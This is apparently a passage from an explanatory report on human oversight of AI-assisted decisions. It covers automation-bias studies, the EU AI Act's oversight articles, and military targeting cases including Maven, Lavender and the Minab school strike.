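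Overall accuracy isn't always the right goal. If punishing an innocent student is worse than letting a guilty one off, a school may want someone to review every accusation of cheating, even if the reviewer also clears some students who cheated. If the reviewer checks only the accusations, no review can make a student's position worse. The reviewer still has to be better than chance at telling the innocent from the guilty, or the school could get the same result by dropping accusations at random.

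### Two experiments close to security work

Most of these studies concern medicine, law or everyday tasks, but Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their two experiments had 135 and 423 participants, who saw a rapid series of images marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their answer. The robot's disagreements were random, so they contained no information about the target.

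When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification about 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second, which made them considerably less accurate. Before the task, they were shown images of civilian suffering caused by strikes so that they wouldn't treat it as a game. Having the robot physically in the room made no difference, and people trusted the most humanlike version on screen only slightly more than the least humanlike.

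The participants weren't soldiers, and they had only a fleeting memory to compare with the robot's opinion. Someone who is unsure and believes the adviser is competent may reasonably change their answer. The experiment is therefore most useful as evidence about reviewers who have no independent information and so can't tell good advice from worthless advice, however serious they believe the decision to be.

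*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), reports an experiment on who is most prone to automation bias, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice attributed to either a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on people's confidence, the difficulty of the task and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

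The experiment didn't assign people different levels of knowledge, so it can't show that a short course would make anyone more credulous. But its results give armed forces a reason to test the effects of their training. The EDPS recommends showing trainees real failures of the system, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias.

### What Article 14 requires and when it applies

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the AI Act's requirement that providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately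 confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The two-person rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under the law.

The companion rule, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together, the two articles cover much of what reviewers need. Neither sets a minimum time per case or expressly protects a reviewer who refuses the machine's advice, though a regulator might read both requirements into the word "support". Neither requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewers catch, and reviewers who know about automation bias may still give in to it.

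Neither duty applies yet, because both belong to the postponed part of the Act, which takes effect in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026, a system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installs its model before December 2027 and never significantly changes the design could therefore stay outside Article 14 indefinitely.

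Technical standards are meant to make these general duties specific. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The Act doesn't cover systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the European Commission explains in its guide to the law.

### Whether a reviewer can excuse a flawed system

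Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms. His first argument is that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect. In one of his earlier experiments, which Barot describes, people estimated defendants' risk of reoffending with help from a score modelled on COMPAS. They did worse than the algorithm alone, couldn't judge its performance or their own, and amplified its bias.

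Green also argues that the policies make matters worse. An agency that couldn't defend a faulty or biased algorithm on its merits can defend it by pointing to the person who approves each result. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agency has less reason to fix or abandon the system. When something goes wrong, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame, although the agency and the developer chose the system and set the working conditions.

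The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in her account, which the EDPS cites, the moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the person working closest to it. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show. American investigators found that the safety driver's distraction kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's design did too little to ensure she was supervising the car.

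Even attentive reviewers may favor their employer over the people they judge. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some got recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

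Defenders of human review can reply that most of this evidence concerns reviews that institutions set up badly. The law students caught more defects when the software showed them where to look, and people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to think before seeing them. The EDPS, which accepts much of Green's diagnosis, still regards review as one safeguard among several. It suggests having two people judge important cases independently and rotating supervisors so they don't get too close to the institution.

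Institutions can also find out whether their reviewers catch errors. An audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were paying attention. If a system was right 95 per cent of the time, reviewers who made no mistakes would agree with it that often, but so would careless reviewers who changed one case in 20 at random.

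A better test is to plant known errors. Airport security software does this by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage, then telling screeners at once whether they spotted them. A bank could put 100 files with deliberate mistakes among an officer's cases. If the officer caught 30, the true detection rate would probably be between 21 and 39 per cent, and the bank shouldn't present this review as a dependable safeguard.

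Green's own proposal is compatible with this reply. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he would make them show that using it is appropriate and that their form of oversight works, and he would let the public review the evidence. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether institutions will pay for review that passes such a test. The Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 debt requests a year, which take about 2,000 hours at four minutes each. The trained assistants who audited its cases needed 14.1 minutes per case, or about 7,050 hours for the same number. If the software saved court staff as much time as it saved the students, the total would fall to about 5,200 hours, still more than two and a half times the court's current 2,000.

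## Human review of AI-assisted military targeting

A person whom an army has wrongly put on a target list usually doesn't know about the list, can't ask to see the evidence, and may be killed before anybody notices the mistake. The analysts who prepare the target, the lawyers who review it and the commander who approves it therefore have to raise any objections before the strike. Investigators can later establish what went wrong, which may prevent similar mistakes.

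### Where software enters the targeting cycle

American forces choose and attack targets in six phases, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis. The commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank possible targets, and specialists work out which weapons would be effective. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the attack, and staff assess the result. Under American doctrine, a military lawyer takes part at each level of command to confirm that proposed targets are lawful.

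Decision support systems do much of their work in the second phase, when staff develop targets. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can suggest targets and help staff compare ways of striking them, including the fuel and munitions needed. Maven has used Anthropic's language model Claude to scan and summarise documents.

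Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, also trained software to find people and vehicles in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor called Barakat said that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection couldn't show whether the people in it were fighters.

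These systems also let armed forces strike far more targets. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, reports 13,000 over 38 days in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

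A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had much longer to spend on each one, because staff prepare fixed targets in advance and many people work at once. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 25 people one week, which an armed force planning a war can provide. Targets that staff find during the fighting are harder to check, because they may move before reviewers finish.

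Speed can also protect people. Brennan reports that an American general credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence about threats to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. There is no time for further review when a pilot is in danger, but reviewers can take another day to check a building that has stood in the same place for decades.

### What the law of war asks of the approver

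Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but Just Security explains that states widely regard its main targeting rules as customary law, which also binds countries outside the treaty. Four of these rules matter most to someone who approves a target.

- Distinction: forces may attack only military objectives, combatants and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".
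- Proportionality: forces may not launch an attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage.
- Verification: people who plan or approve an attack must do everything feasible to confirm that the target isn't civilian. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available.
- Presumption of civilian status: if there is doubt about whether a school or another normally civilian building is in military use, they must presume that it isn't. Article 50 of the treaty has a similar presumption for people.

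A mistake about distinction can undermine the other judgements. An officer who believes that a school is an empty naval building will expect almost no civilian deaths, so may approve a strike that seems proportionate. Verification protects civilians from this error only if somebody looks for evidence that the target is civilian as well as evidence that it is military.

The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption, so it provides no threshold for a model's score. It does settle which way to resolve doubt, and it requires a judgement about what a person or building is doing now. A statistical model estimates something else, such as how closely a man's phone records resemble those of people an army has already labelled as fighters. The sceptic's objection to treating a correlation as a finding about a person is especially strong here, because resembling a fighter doesn't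 make a civilian a lawful target.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972, an online magazine run by Israelis and Palestinians. The officers said that during the war in Gaza the army had used a system called Lavender to score residents by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said Lavender had flagged up to 37,000 people as suspected fighters early in the war.

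Abraham also quotes a book by an Israeli intelligence commander on how to build such a model. The book suggests features such as belonging to a messaging group with a known fighter and often changing phones or addresses. If Lavender used features like these, they would have become much weaker evidence once the war forced most of Gaza's population to move.

According to the officers, the army checked several hundred flagged people by hand, found that about 90 per cent were members of armed groups, and then allowed much wider use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) cites Abraham's report when it warns that AI can act as a "permission structure" for killing, with nobody clearly accountable.

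The Israeli military denies this account. It said it did not use AI to identify fighters or predict whether somebody was one. It described the system as a database that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence, and said they had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition.

In both accounts, software helped analysts handle information about suspected fighters. The accounts differ on whether it suggested who was a fighter and on how much checking followed. Neither the software nor the case files are public, so outsiders can't resolve the disagreement. A sample of the files, with a record of what each analyst consulted and for how long, would help considerably to resolve it.

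If the officers are right that each check took 20 seconds, 37,000 checks would have taken about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one officer. Even at ten minutes each, they would have taken almost 6,200 hours, or about four weeks' work for 40 people.

What reviewers check matters as much as how long they spend checking. If 10 per cent of the flags were wrong, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people. The officers checked each person's sex because the armed groups had no women in those roles, so this check could only remove women. If a fifth of the wrongly flagged people were women, a perfect check would remove those 740 women and leave 2,960 men. Spending an hour on each check would not improve this result unless the reviewer had other information about whether each man was a fighter. In the simulated drone strikes described earlier, people readily deferred to a machine when they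 lacked such information.

The 10 per cent figure is uncertain. If the army had checked 300 people, the margin of error would have been about 3.4 percentage points, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes among 37,000 flags. That range assumes the hand check was always right, although the analysts relied on intelligence too. It also applies only to the threshold the army used in the test. One officer told Abraham that the number of people flagged changed with the threshold, and a lower threshold adds people with weaker links to an armed group.

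### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

According to the officers, the 90 per cent figure was the share of flagged people who belonged to armed groups. But "90 per cent accurate" could equally mean that the system finds 90 per cent of fighters, or that it classifies 90 per cent of the whole population correctly. These meanings have very different consequences when fighters are rare.

Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are fighters, and a model correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters, or 18,000 people. If it also mistakenly flags 1 per cent of the 980,000 civilians, that adds 9,800 people. The table compares the results for this and two other false alarm rates.

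| Civilians wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct | Share of everyone classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18,000 | 98,000 | 16% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% | 98.8% |
| 0.2% | 18,000 | 1,960 | 90% | 99.6% |

An official could truthfully cite a figure of 90 per cent for all three models, because each finds 90 per cent of fighters. But in the first row, about five out of six flagged people are civilians. To match the hand check in Abraham's report, the model needs a false alarm rate as low as about 0.2 per cent. A commander therefore needs to know how many civilians the system flags as well as how many fighters it finds.

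The result also depends on where forces use the model. In a district where 1,000 of 1,000,000 people are fighters, the same model from the middle row would flag 900 fighters and 9,990 civilians, so only 8 per cent of its flags would be correct. A reviewer who relied on the earlier figure of 65 per cent would greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged person is a fighter.

A second source can help a great deal if it is independent. Suppose that analysts watch each of the 27,800 people flagged in the middle row and confirm the flag for 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians. The list would then contain 16,200 fighters and 98 civilians, so more than 99 per cent of the remaining targets would be correct, though 1,800 fighters would have been dropped. But if the second source repeats the phone data that produced the first flag, both checks will tend to misidentify the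 same civilians. An officer who sees two matching reports therefore needs to know whether they have a common origin.

### How a school stayed on a target list

American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The available evidence suggests that the error came from an old database entry, and no prediction about anybody's behaviour seems to have been involved.

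According to Just Security, the school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Between 2013 and 2016, the building was fenced off from the base, watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The school painted its walls blue and pink and marked out a sports field. Publicly available satellite images showed the change. A Reuters investigation, published in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found the school's website.

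The Decoder, summarising a report in the *Los Angeles Times*, says that an American intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that the note did not reach the people choosing targets because their systems weren't connected. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to American commands, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used the agency's data to set the coordinates without checking it against newer images.

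Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the problem went beyond a single missed note, because people inside the military knew that entries this old could be wrong and planners went ahead without rechecking them.

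Counts of the dead in the Minab strike differ. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty International counted 156, including more than 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168, according to the Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). An early report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a count of at least 175.

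Accounts also differ on how many missiles hit the school, with Just Security describing three and the UN mission two. The number matters because Just Security reports that children sheltered in a prayer room after the first strike and the second hit that room. Whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles depends on whether an officer was watching and whether the crew launched them all together. The military has not explained either point.

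### People, Maven or both

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people rather than AI, which had been the early suspect. They said that the compound had probably been on a list that Central Command had built up over decades. Staff would have reviewed the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the attack, and if they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked a computer vision system to compare newer images with older ones. It is unclear whether anyone did. Without that comparison, reviewers had little reason to doubt the compound's place on the list.

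Bloomberg's investigation in September attributed a larger role to software. According to EconoTimes's summary, people involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

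These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The DIA's error was human and probably predated Maven. Maven may then have turned the old entry into a new recommendation, and staff may have taken the recommendation as a sign that the entry had been checked. Just Security raises this possibility, saying that software could have "laundered" the error by giving it an appearance of analytical confidence. It also notes that officials considered an AI error unlikely.

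None of this establishes whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The building could have stayed on the list and passed an equally hurried review on paper. Or slower planning might have given someone time to open a new satellite image. Choosing between these possibilities requires knowing what each reviewer saw and did, which the Pentagon's investigation should contain.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November, according to O'Connor. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress had demanded them in July. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. According to a July report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence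 almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

Outside investigators have had to work without American help. American officials did not answer the UN mission's requests for information. The mission interviewed 73 people about abuses by both governments and studied satellite images, photographs and video. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that the mission concluded the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. It also concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", which ruled out a stray missile meant for the base next door.

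The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Before the mission reported, Just Security thought a mistake based on old data would fall short of the intent needed for the crime of deliberately attacking a civilian object. It considered a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic, because a prosecutor would only have to prove that a service member had negligently failed to perform a duty. President Trump said in June that nobody had done it on purpose. That may be true, but the duty to verify targets exists partly to prevent accidental strikes on places like schools.

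### Which errors an explanation would reveal

The school and the Lavender testimony involve several kinds of mistake, and an explanation of the software's output would help with some more than others. Abraham's sources attributed the first three errors in the table to Lavender.

| Error | What a faithful explanation would reveal | What would expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian uses a phone that once belonged to a fighter | The phone raised his score | Evidence of who uses the phone now |
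| A civilian has the same name and nickname as a fighter | The name matched | A photograph or another identifying detail |
| The training data count rescue workers as fighters | Habits typical of rescue workers raise scores | An audit of the labels |
| A detected vehicle carries farm workers | The software recognised a vehicle | Observation of the people inside |
| The database lists a school as part of a base | The recommendation relied on that entry | A recent image or a web search |

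An explanation helps most with the mislabelled training data. No single case would show the problem, but if a developer saw that working shifts typical of ambulance crews raised people's scores, they would have good reason to inspect the labels. The pneumonia researchers made a similar discovery about asthma, and like them, the developer would have to look before anyone used the model.

For the phone and the shared name, an explanation can only show the analyst what to check. The analyst still has to find out who is carrying the phone, which may take longer than the army wants to wait. If the analyst can't find out, the legal presumption should protect the person, but only if someone applies it.

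At Minab, a perfectly faithful explanation of the recommendation would have given the DIA's entry as the reason. An officer who trusted the agency would have found this reassuring. The explanation would have helped only if it had also included the date the entry was last checked and the officer had been willing to act on that information. Any system can store a source and a date, and doing so doesn't require insight into a complicated model.

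As with the loan applicant whose paid-off debt was still on file, correcting one record would have reversed the decision. The applicant could send the bank a receipt, but the school's teachers had no way to send Central Command anything and no reason to think they needed to. The people who held the wrong entry therefore had to look for the evidence against it themselves.

To protect the children, somebody had to check every entry in the database, not just a sample. Suppose that ten entries in a list of 1,000 targets are out of date. An audit of 100 entries chosen at random has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Finding one would warn the military that its list is unreliable, but the audit would probably miss any particular school.

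Software could do much of that work. In the process Albergotti describes, people had to notice something strange before they asked a computer to compare images. The military could instead have the computer compare old and new images of every site on the list, and search for each address online, before people reviewed the results. If it found changes at 150 of 1,000 sites, reviewing those 150 for half an hour each would take 75 hours. The software would miss some changes, so reviewers would still need to look at the other sites, but they could start with the ones it flagged.

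### Whether officers need explainable systems

Advocates of explainability think people who approve targets can't carry out their legal duties if they don't know why software recommends a target. The legal scholar Scott Sullivan's 2024 article *Targeting in the Black Box*, which the legal magazine JUSTICE cites, calls for armed forces to make explainability a priority again. An officer who sees only a numerical score, like the one the Israeli officers described, can't judge whether it reflects a man's own role in an armed group or his brother's, and so can't know what to verify.

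A 2024 Human Rights Watch analysis of Israel's digital tools in Gaza argued that the military was relying on faulty data and rough approximations in ways that could break the rules on distinction and precaution. On this view, an explanation helps only if the information behind it is good enough to support a judgement about a particular person. A briefing from Human Rights Watch (2026) places this research within its longer campaign to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

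In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman objects to the way armed forces use the word "accuracy". She argues that talk of precise weapons distracts from whether forces have identified the right target. Minab fits her argument closely, because the missile that hit the school was precise. According to Amnesty, guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound.

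The political theorist Elke Schwarz is more concerned with how these systems affect the people who use them. She argues that when software presents people as data to process quickly, operators have less room to think about killing as a moral decision. A better explanation wouldn't solve this problem, and a smoother display might make it worse. Her argument is hard to test, but the testimony about 20-second checks describes the kind of routine she fears.

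In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood thinks advocates expect too much of explainability. He points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and that much of the AI in military use is simple enough to explain. For opaque systems, he argues, explanations mainly help designers and the people who look for faults. Operators instead need to know when they can rely on a system and how to work with it. Wood also warns that an explanation may make operators think mistakes are less likely than they are.

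The experiments on explanations and overreliance support Wood's warning, and the errors in the table support much of his division of labour. His argument is weaker for the lawyers and investigators who act for the person targeted, because they don't operate the system and need more than a feeling for when it works. A lawyer with an hour to review a target file can use an explanation to decide which source to question. An investigator may need an explanation to find out whether the fault lay in the data, the model or the review.

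Military officers usually defend decision support on other grounds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and make better decisions faster than the enemy can react. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. Albergotti makes the strongest case that AI could save civilians, arguing that software can process far more images and documents than human analysts and that a simple web search might have revealed the school.

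The claim about saving civilians is plausible, but whether it holds depends on what commanders ask the software to find. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them. He added that civilian casualties often result from unquestioned assumptions, and that AI can make these errors happen faster. A military can't find out whether its tools are helping unless it assesses each strike afterward.

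There is little evidence from actual use. Shabibi examined Somalia, where American forces began using Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm rose, and Shabibi found no sign that Maven reduced it. Maven may not have caused the rise, because the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there earlier that year. A fair test would compare similar strikes prepared with and without Maven, but the military still keeps secret which strikes Maven helped to prepare.

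Giving a commander the final decision is an important safeguard only if the commander has grounds for refusing. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence for each target. Brennan, the Air Force officer, wants analysts to know when to question a machine's recommendation. To question the recommendation at Minab, a commander would have needed a recent image or a colleague whose job was to look for civilians. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the specialists with that job never assessed the site.

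### What American policy and the Geneva talks cover

The Pentagon's main rule on this subject is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't set a minimum review time or specify what information a reviewer must have. It covers weapons, so it doesn't directly govern software that helps staff draw up target lists for ordinary missiles. In January 2026, a month before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy for the armed forces.

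Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, called this a "big change". The bill is one of several in 2026 that would restrict military AI or protect civilians from it, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*.

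A broader directive would bring systems like Maven under the rule on human judgement, but people appear to have exercised their judgement at Minab and got it wrong. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Congress could write more specific duties into the law, such as forbidding strikes on fixed targets unless somebody has checked a recent image, and requiring the military to record who checked it and when.

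International talks have focused on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for them after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The text will not cover a system that recommends a school as a target to an officer who then approves the strike, unless the experts define autonomous weapons very broadly.
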